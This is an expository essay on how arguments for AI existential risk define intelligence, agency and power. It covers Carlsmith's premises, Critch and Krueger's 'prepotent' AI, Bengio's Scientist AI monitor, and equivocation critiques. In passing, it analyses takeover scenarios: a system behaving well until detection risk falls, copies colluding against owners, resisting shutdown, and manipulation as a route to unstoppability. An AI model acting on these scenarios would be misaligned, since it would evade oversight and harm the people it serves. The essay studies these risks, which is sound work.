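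Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every mind on one absolute scale. His own measure still produces a number, but only after someone has chosen the tasks and their values, a choice he called subjective. He allowed fair comparisons only between systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level from similar starting knowledge. Within those limits, he accepted that intelligence can be compared. He wrote that there is no reason in advance to think human efficiency is the maximum, and that a system that learned more efficiently or across a wider range would have "intelligence beyond that of humans". In 2017 he had denied that general intelligence exists, so his premise had changed more than Yudkowsky's.

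Chollet's definition also suits the growth premise better than Legg and Hutter's, because it measures the ability to learn, which is a cause of performance, while theirs adds up performance itself. A system that learns new fields efficiently might learn AI design and improve its successors' ability to learn. But Chollet's formula doesn't show that each improvement would make the next one easier.

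Chollet's definition leaves out how skilled a system is, which matters for the advantage premise. A system that became a superb hacker through enormous amounts of training might score low on his measure and still do great damage. But efficient learning matters once people fight back. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. They won because only they could adapt, and people would lose that advantage against a machine that learned as efficiently as they do.

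## 2016–2022: Risk stated in terms of agency and impact

A year before Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, Holden Karnofsky found a way to discuss advanced AI without comparing minds. He ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make AI risk a priority, and he wanted a name for the kinds of AI that would matter most. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

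### Defining AI by its effects

That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it could do, unaided, all the work human scientists would have to do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It also counts if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of all wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Finally, it counts if it drives the transition itself, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might.

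A system could qualify as transformative while lacking many human abilities. His examples include AI that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and AI that makes surveillance far more effective by reducing the labour of interpreting data. Even so, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* uses the term for a much larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

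Karnofsky gave two reasons for including such narrow systems. First, their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, he was trying to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, some of which would not require engineers to reproduce most of what a human brain does. Neither reason was a reply to people who deny that intelligence is one thing.

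The definition of transformative AI covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so AI that did most of the world's paid work would count even if it stayed under human control. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe also has to explain why people could not stop it.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that is at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity. "At least as impactful" means the effects would be as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Unstoppable" means no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed to try. A change that people could redirect but not stop or reverse would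 still count as unstoppable.

A prepotent technology does not have to resemble a mind. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. They avoided the term "superintelligence" because a dangerous system may not need all the abilities in Bostrom's definition, and because his argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence seems to assume that it acts roughly like a rational agent. They wanted a concept that would remain useful if the technology changed. Their explanation discusses Bostrom but none of the critics of a single scale of intelligence, so their motive was to make fewer assumptions rather than to answer those critics.

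Critch and Krueger also don't mention goals when they argue that prepotent AI would probably kill us. People need oxygen, liquid water, a narrow range of temperatures and complicated food, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would, if they continued, eventually remove something people need. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that people would be about as likely to survive an arbitrary prepotent system as an arbitrary planet. Pinker's complaint about alpha-male psychology doesn't affect this argument, which doesn't assume that an AI wants to dominate anyone. But engineers would not choose a system at random, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

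The advantage premise becomes true by definition, as it does when intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, and the difficulty is now to show that such a system could exist. Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might produce one. Fast self-replication is narrow, like the virus. "Technological autonomy" means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals, which is about as broad as superintelligence. They illustrate the third, social manipulation, with the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one person's influential language during a time of unrest. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but not that it can make anyone unstoppable, since that person had human abilities and foreign armies destroyed his regime.

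The condition about unanimous agreement also leaves out an important danger. Societies are seldom unanimous, so AI could drive humanity to extinction even if people could have prevented it at any point by agreeing to. Critch and Krueger recognise this possibility and set it aside.

### Drexler's services

Bostrom's scenarios usually centred on one powerful system. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Bostrom's institute, thought this was the wrong picture of advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking about services instead, meaning "tasks performed to serve a client", such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. He equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a new service is itself a service, and many specialised systems could provide it together. In his slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*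 (2019), he wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

He also divided intelligence into learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can collect data from thousands of copies of a system, train a new version centrally and release it as a fixed product that no longer learns. So a system with superhuman competence need not be able to change itself, and Drexler thought that definitions of superintelligence had obscured this by failing to distinguish the two.

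In his version of the growth premise, advances in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks, including those of AI research, which will then speed up. The feedback runs through a whole industry rather than a single improving mind, and none of the work, such as designing chips or building tests, requires a system that is good at everything. This is a good reply to critics who deny that there is a general faculty. A machine that was good at AI design but poor at persuasion could build another machine for persuasion, much as Chalmers had argued that a system with high G could create others with high H.

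But much depends on the claim that AI can automate *all* human tasks, which again assumes broad ability, this time in the whole collection of systems. Someone who doubts that AI will master tasks that offer little data and no clear measure of success can reject that claim, whether one system or many would do the work.

Drexler cited 2017 essays by Kelly and Chollet when he wrote that the assumption that an intelligence explosion must wait for self-improving agents "has encouraged skepticism and complacency". He did not present the essays as having changed his mind, and they are unlikely to have prompted his work, since he began circulating parts of it in December 2016. He said he wrote it because of a growing gap between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that companies were developing.

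Drexler thought AI services would be easier to control than agents. A translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has produced the text. The orthogonality thesis also allows a highly intelligent system to have small goals with a time limit, and seizing power would get in the way of those. Drexler still expected serious risks, because people could use such services to do harm or to build dangerous agents.

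He predicted that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" over services. This looks wrong today, since AI companies sell agents that take on whole projects. A customer who wants to make money by any legal means, for example, gains more from a system that decides what to do next than from a menu of services. But many of these agents are fixed models that use separate tools and divide work among themselves, which is closer to his picture than to a single mind rewriting itself.

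### Why Ngo kept the comparison

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) doubted that training systems task by task would go as far as Drexler expected. A developer can't train an AI chief executive on millions of examples of running a company, because there haven't been that many comparable companies. Ngo expected abilities like running a company to come from systems that learn general skills on other tasks and then apply them. His evidence included OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word in a text and then did well on other language tasks without further training.

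His argument has four premises. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Their goals will conflict with ours, in that they aim at outcomes we consider undesirable and trade off against what we want. As a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo kept the comparison premise but made it more demanding. His standard for superintelligence is doing better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated without help from other advanced AI. Such a system would surpass humans under nearly any weighting of abilities, but the claim that people will build one is harder to support. Ngo writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that he began the project because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. He found the early ones less relevant to modern machine learning, so he was responding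 to new technology rather than to critics.

In a discussion below the post, a reader complained that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals makes more of it helpful by definition, whereas this should be a hypothesis that evidence could refute. For instance, an agent might do better if it could prove that it was not clever enough to cheat its partners. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful. But he thought that defining intelligence by behaviour had been a good move, partly because it made superintelligence easier to discuss when people were "much more allergic" to such talk.

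### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, went furthest in removing the word "intelligence" from the argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he used it for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and wrote that "very little will rest on the term". In a footnote he called intelligence "highly multi-dimensional" but thought comparisons were still possible, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. He invited anyone who objected to the word to replace it with the list of abilities.

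In the footnote, Carlsmith cites a 2017 work by Ben Garfinkel and others on objections to the possibility of greater-than-human intelligence, and thanks Garfinkel for discussing the point. This is good evidence that the objection affected the wording. Carlsmith also said that he wanted to respond to objections made since the early work, naming Pinker and Drexler among the objectors. But he said he wanted to take account of the rise of machine learning too, so the critics were not the only reason for the reconstruction.

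He declined to define intelligence as "optimization power" or "achieving objectives", so the premise that greater intelligence brings an advantage remains open to doubt. He doubted the usual argument for it, which compares people with chimpanzees. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Carlsmith also chose not to rely on "transformative AI", although his own employer had introduced the term. An AI that disempowered humanity would certainly transform the world, but that is the result he was trying to predict and can't serve as its cause. He described systems by three properties instead:

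- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
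- **Strategic awareness:** the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

He called a system with all three an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A program that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner only if it does so to promote its own objectives.

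The argument concerns existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defined as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
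| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

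The result is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not satisfy every premise. In a note from May 2022, he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

He called these numbers subjective and unstable, and warned that multiplying many of them can mislead. When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing the argument into more steps lowers the overall probability.

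Still, the arithmetic shows how much each disagreement matters. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, would raise the total from about 5 to about 8 per cent. A reader who thinks power takes more than intelligence, and so lowers only the figure for disempowerment, from 40 to 5 per cent, would reduce the total to about 0.6 per cent. On Carlsmith's figures, doubt about whether ability brings power could therefore change the estimate far more than doubt about whether anyone can build such systems.

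He took that doubt seriously. A system that beats the best individual workers does not necessarily beat the best human organisations, which will have AI of their own. The system may need chips, which are made in factories that cost billions of dollars, and scientific work may require laboratories that are hard to hide. He expected some failures to be harmful but containable, and thought they might lead to new laws, product recalls or international bans. But many copies of one system might coordinate better than any group of people, and a system might behave well for years until the risk of being caught had fallen. These questions, much like the rows of Bostrom's table of abilities, are about particular resources and opponents, and they can't be answered by defining intelligence.

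### Where broad ability comes back

Carlsmith's first property refers only to "some set of tasks", so a superhuman hacker that could do nothing else might seem to qualify. He accepted that his condition covers some systems too weak to threaten anyone, and wrote that he had yet to hear of a threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger. The precise threshold he favoured was automation that does roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is also the broadest, though he did not think the danger required that much.

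The tasks themselves also require broad knowledge. Unlike a chess player, who works within fixed rules, a military strategist has to understand weapons, weather, money, domestic politics and the enemy commander's character. Strategic awareness requires still more breadth, because a system must predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off or if it had more computing power. Carlsmith allowed that many smaller systems could supply these abilities together. His argument therefore assumes a wide range of abilities that somehow serve the same objectives, but not a general faculty.

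The list of tasks also depends on the state of the world. Hacking is more valuable in a country with automated factories and power grids, and less valuable where defences have improved. Carlsmith admitted that the tasks that confer power could change dramatically as society and technology change. So no one can determine whether a system has "advanced capability" by examining the system alone.

Even so, dividing the argument this way made it easier to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a set of similar claims and examines the evidence on some of those claims. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a model for this knowledge without deciding how intelligent the model is, and they now test for dangerous abilities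 in the same way.

### Agency also has parts

A critic can object that agency is not one thing either. Carlsmith partly agreed, writing that resemblance to human planning varies along many dimensions. He listed confusion about such concepts among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He was unsure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, plans or has only learned complex habits that look like planning. For practical purposes, he counted a system as a planner if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it uses a model of the world to pursue objectives.

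Ngo had already divided agency into six abilities. An agent with self-awareness understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means considering many possible sequences of actions, and consequentialism means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale means taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence means that the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, and flexibility means that it changes its plans when circumstances change. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A government considers effects decades ahead but may lack coherence, because its departments work against each other. A chess program is coherent but takes account of nothing beyond the current game.

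In 2025 the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made a similar division, describing AI agents by their autonomy, their power to affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. They grade a system on each property separately and present the grades as a profile, with no total score.

If agency has several parts, ranking all agents requires choosing how to weight them, as it does with minds. An argument like Carlsmith's doesn't need a ranking, because it sets a minimum for each property. Suppose one system scores 8 out of 10 for planning and 2 for strategic awareness, and another scores 5 for both. If the minimum is 4 for each, only the second qualifies, and nobody has to decide which is more of an agent. But someone still has to choose the minimums, and if the one for planning is raised to 6, neither system qualifies. Two people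 can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is dangerous in Carlsmith's sense, though they will know which minimum they disagree about.

### Bengio's proposal to remove agency

If danger requires several properties at once, engineers could try to leave one out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They propose keeping the intelligence and reducing the other two as far as possible.

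Bengio and his colleagues call the result a "Scientist AI". One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would be designed to explain the world rather than to please people or change anything. They suggest using it for scientific research and as a guard on AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would not go ahead if the estimate was too high.

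The proposal accepts that machines may become far more intelligent than people, so it draws little on critics of that idea. Like Pinker, it distinguishes intelligence from the wish to dominate, but it assumes that engineers have to keep the two separate rather than getting that separation by default. It bears most directly on the part of Carlsmith's argument about incentives to build APS systems. He had left a 20 per cent chance that those incentives would be weak, mainly because specialised or non-agentic systems might do the work just as well. If that chance were 60 per cent and nothing else changed, his overall risk estimate would fall from about 5 to about 2.6 per cent.

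The incentives are also the main difficulty. Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, and thought they might emerge in more sophisticated systems even if nobody wanted them. A developer could also turn a question-answering system such as the Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that supplies a goal, repeatedly queries the system for the best action to achieve it, carries out that action and reports the result back. Keeping such a system non-agentic would therefore require controlling how people use it as well as how they train it.

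## 2016–2026: The charge that "intelligence" changes meaning within the argument

Bengio's proposal assumes that engineers can separate a machine's intelligence from its goals. The orthogonality thesis makes a similar separation, and some critics think it works only because "intelligence" means one thing in that thesis and something else in the rest of the argument for AI risk. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. For example, grandmasters are strong players, and strong players are hard to knock off the ball, but it doesn't follow that grandmasters are. Both premises are true, but "strong" means good at chess in the first and physically powerful in the second.

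A single change in the meaning of "intelligence" makes the argument invalid, so a critic who makes this charge doesn't have to deny any premise or offer a theory of intelligence.

### Vinding on goals and cognitive ability

In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding complained that people who discuss superintelligent AI often don't say what intelligence is. He soon dropped the word and wrote about the ability to achieve goals instead.

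In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding found a clear case of the shift in Lukas Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Gloor used Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and wrote that the agents best at achieving goals, all things considered, are the most likely to shape the future, and that the most ambitious AI researchers are trying to build this kind of intelligence. Vinding answered that these researchers are only trying to improve machines' cognitive abilities. People also achieve goals with engines and solar panels, which AI researchers don't work on. He compared the shift to a "motte and bailey", the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged.

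Vinding imagined everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Cleverer people could improve them, but he estimated that most machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice. People could also build more machines, but that takes energy and equipment. This is a fair objection to predictions of explosive growth. It is less relevant to whether machines could take control, because a machine could take over an economy without making it more efficient.

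Gloor's argument can be repaired by adding the premise that large gains in cognitive ability lead to large gains in the ability to achieve goals. Vinding doubted this premise because computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had slightly declined. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose growth has slowed even though it uses its own chips to design better ones. But Intel relied on human engineers throughout, so its history is weak evidence about what would happen if machines did all the work.

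### Three meanings in Bostrom's book

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, identified three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. It then assessed how likely four steps in Bostrom's argument would be under each meaning.

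| | Human cognitive tasks | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Very unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All of Bostrom's superpowers | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Very unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every step likely. The author admitted that the entries are vague and subjective, and some of them are open to dispute.

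In the first row, the author argued that Bostrom needs the first meaning to show that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, since designing AI is a cognitive task. Bostrom then needs the second meaning for his equation, in which intelligence grows in proportion to itself. The author wrote that if intelligence is a mixture of abilities, the equation has no single variable.

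But several variables can also produce explosive growth. Suppose a system's skill at writing algorithms increases each year by half its skill at running experiments, and its skill at running experiments increases by half its skill at writing algorithms. If both skills start at 100, they reach 150 after one year and 225 after two. If they start at 100 and 20, they reach 110 and 70, then 145 and 125, and before long both grow by about 50 per cent a year. If skill at experiments instead stays at 100, skill at algorithms grows linearly, by only 50 points a year.

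A commenter made this point without the numbers, saying an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. The author replied that this makes the argument for rapid growth much weaker. The commenter was right about the mathematics, but Bostrom still had to show that the abilities improve one another.

On goals, the author argued that human cognitive tasks include pondering moral dilemmas and questioning one's own desires, and that a machine that did these well would be very unlikely to insist on filling the universe with paper clips.

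### Müller and Cannon's argument

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, published a stricter version of this last point in a philosophy journal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reason roughly as follows:

1. The standard argument starts from the "singularity claim", that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
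2. It adds the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. It concludes that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, because such a system might have goals that conflict with human survival.
4. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
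5. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and revise them. A system with much more general intelligence should be able to do so too.
6. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. This does not include questioning the goal.
7. The two premises are therefore about different things, and the conclusion does not follow.

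Müller and Cannon think both premises are true in their own senses. They then tried to save the argument by using one sense throughout.

If both premises are about general intelligence, they argued, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. A chess program, for example, threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of winning by killing its opponent.

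Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that can widen its view this far should stop before questioning its goal. They imagined a vastly improved AlphaGo and listed thoughts it could have under the standard argument, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. They also listed thoughts the argument seems to rule out, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They found the distinction arbitrary.

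They did not conclude that AI is safe. A highly capable instrumental system could still cause great damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

Two months later the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the argument needs only one kind of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he holds that all intelligence is instrumental, because he couldn't think of any part of it that doesn't serve a goal.

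He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but pointed out that it would need a standard to judge them by. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paper clips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by the number of paper clips that would result, which would usually be lower, so it would keep its original goal.

Häggström also described an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paper clips. The machine reflects on its final goal and changes it using only instrumental reasoning, because the change produces more paper clips.

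He answered the two lists by separating the ability to consider a thought from the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. In a footnote he defined an increase in intelligence as improvement on at least one dimension with no loss on any other. Mind A outranks mind B in the table of imaginary minds by the same rule, so his reply does not rely on a single scale.

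Häggström admitted that his reasoning was partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. That assumption could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He was sceptical of this combination but thought it deserved some probability.

Someone who believes in objective morality can still doubt the other two conditions. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post that defends moral realism, gives that view a probability of about 85 per cent. If each of the other conditions then has an even chance, the probability that all three hold is 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21 per cent. If meeting all three removed the danger completely, a risk of 10 per cent would fall to about 8 per cent. But the danger could remain even if all three were met. Häggström noted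 that if the true morality required maximising pleasure, a machine might have moral reasons to replace us with matter that feels more of it.

### Testing the two repairs

The argument holds up better with general intelligence in both premises than Müller and Cannon allowed. People reflect on their goals and still end up with very different ones. When Cannon presented the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a commenter gave as examples Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To make us safe, reflection would have to lead machines to goals that leave us alive and in control. Müller answered that he and Cannon assumed the results of reflection would not be random. Another commenter pointed out that this assumption isn't enough to make us safe, since machines might reliably conclude that humans are evil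 beings who have enslaved them.

The argument also requires only that one possible system be capable enough to escape our control and have goals that conflict with ours, rather than that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the same discussion, Müller accepted that the argument might not need the premise that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control, and that it would then have "a different shape". These weaker premises establish that there is a risk, but not how large it is.

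Instrumental intelligence can also work in both premises, because a machine can consider new means without questioning its goal. Müller and Cannon's own example shows this. They compared a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view but still wants to win the war. Müller and Cannon's second list also includes the thought that world domination may involve suffering, but any good planner could predict that without caring about it.

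Another commenter cited a version of Hutter's AIXI, which is superintelligent in theory and never changes its goal. Someone objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That is true, and it makes AIXI a good example of purely instrumental intelligence.

The charge of equivocation exposes the argument's assumption that an AI has a single final goal to protect, though it doesn't defeat the argument. AIXI and the paper-clip machine have goals that somebody wrote down, but companies train language models on examples and feedback, and the resulting system may have no such goal. Researchers would need experiments to learn how that system's goals would change if it reflected on them, since neither Müller and Cannon's definitions nor Häggström's can answer that question.

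### The debate between Russell and Mitchell

In 2021 Russell debated the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Munk Debates podcast. Mitchell has also criticised the AI risk argument in writing. The motion was that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post about the debate, much of it depended on the meaning of the word "intelligence".

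Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhuman. Russell replied with the orthogonality thesis and added that people can't easily write down everything they value in one objective.

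According to the post, Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. The author wished they had debated whether a machine that is intelligent only in Russell's sense would be dangerous.

Mitchell's view is reasonable as a point about language, but a machine that people decline to call "intelligent" could still use up the energy. She could make the stronger factual claim that a machine would have to understand people well to outmanoeuvre them, and would therefore know what its instructions meant. This would make innocent misunderstandings less likely, but it wouldn't show that the machine would do what people meant. Pinker's similar argument left the same gap. A commenter compared such a machine to a child who learns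 what its parents wanted it to want but keeps its own desires.

Mitchell's claim would be more reassuring if training machines to understand people's intentions also made them tend to follow those intentions. Researchers can test whether it does, but the answer doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

### When intelligence means power

When someone asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what intelligence is, he said it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepted the point and added that, by that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

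If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. Vinding had used similar examples in 2017, when he wrote that putting the mathematician John von Neumann in charge would be a poor way to achieve world domination, and that Putin's or Trump's brain would be a better place to look for a talent for it. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related line between intelligence, a person's cognitive capacity, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things like technology.

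The Stalin example mostly doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's results over many environments. Stalin would have had no party or secret police in most of them. A fair comparison of two minds has to put them in the same position and see which does better. But a machine that does better may still have a much worse position than its human opponents in the real world, so the comparison doesn't show that it would gain power over them. Patel's example therefore counts against anyone who defines intelligence as success and then assumes that skill at science or coding will bring success.

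Patel still expects AI to change who holds power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than one AI to outthink the world. Such firms could also leave people without control if they no longer depended on human workers or obeyed human owners.

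A commenter who takes the risk seriously replied that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of copies of it could cooperate. The copies would do some of the work that a politician has to persuade people to do. The AI would still need officials and soldiers to obey it, unless machines replaced them too.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor replace the concept of intelligence with those of power and control. They describe the danger as a sequence in which AI systems become more capable, gain more power and finally escape human control. They expect capabilities to keep growing, so they want to stop capable systems from gaining too much power.

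Narayanan defended a related view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. She asked whether he would worry about an AI that could start and run a successful company. He doubted that this was possible even in theory, because success in business means having an edge over competitors, who could use the same AI.

Cotra agreed that the ability is relative. But she thought people might become chief executives only on paper, forced to let AI make every decision because all their competitors did. Narayanan said the world is definitely heading for a point where nobody can compete without AI advice, much as nobody can now run a company without the internet. He wasn't sure this was a safety risk, and expected it to happen gradually over decades.

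His point about competition explains why no company would gain a lasting advantage from AI that everyone has, but not why people would stay in charge of the AI. If every company relied on copies of one system, and those copies worked together against their owners, competition between the companies would not protect anyone. Cotra raised this kind of coordination as a reason to doubt that some AIs will keep others in check.

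They also agreed on what evidence could change Narayanan's mind, without needing to agree on a definition of intelligence. Cotra described a scenario in which AI companies let their own systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money, and Narayanan said this would substantially change his views.

### Whether later arguments kept the meanings apart

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered Maciej Cegłowski, who had accused people worried about AI of playing tricks with definitions. It conceded that the best arguments use some vague terms, but denied that they use ambiguous ones. It also held that the debate hardly changes when people replace phrases like "general intelligence" with other words.

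That is a useful test, and not every statement of the risk passes it. *Playing taboo with intelligence*, an explanation of AI risk for general readers, recommends replacing the word "intelligence" with what one means by it. It then adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and adds that this kind of intelligence let humans dominate other species. With the definition substituted, the claim is that humans came to dominate because they were good at achieving goals, which doesn't explain what made them good at it.

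Carlsmith's argument avoids the charge that "intelligence" changes meaning, because he keeps a system's abilities separate from its success in gaining power. He also doesn't need the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, only the premise that safe systems may be much harder to build. He published in April 2021, three months before Müller and Cannon's paper appeared, so their paper can't have prompted these choices. Bengio and his colleagues later divided agency in a way that is close to the distinction Vinding wanted.

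The charge had less effect on the people it was aimed at. Häggström answered Müller and Cannon and kept the standard argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk last updated Gloor's essay in August 2019, after Vinding's critique, and the essay's summary still uses the phrase "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence".

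## 2020–2025: Objections from the history of testing and from cognitive science

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) argued that people have long used the word "intelligence" to justify ruling over others, and that this history helps to explain why we fear clever machines. Philosophers who charge writers on AI risk with equivocation instead examine what the word means at each step of an argument.

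### Intelligence and the right to rule

Cave starts with Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. Plato's pupil Aristotle defended the existing order by arguing that some people are born to rule because they have more reason, and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. This idea mattered less in Christian Europe, where piety and inheritance did more to justify power. It returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans needed a replacement for hereditary rule and colonisers an excuse for conquest.

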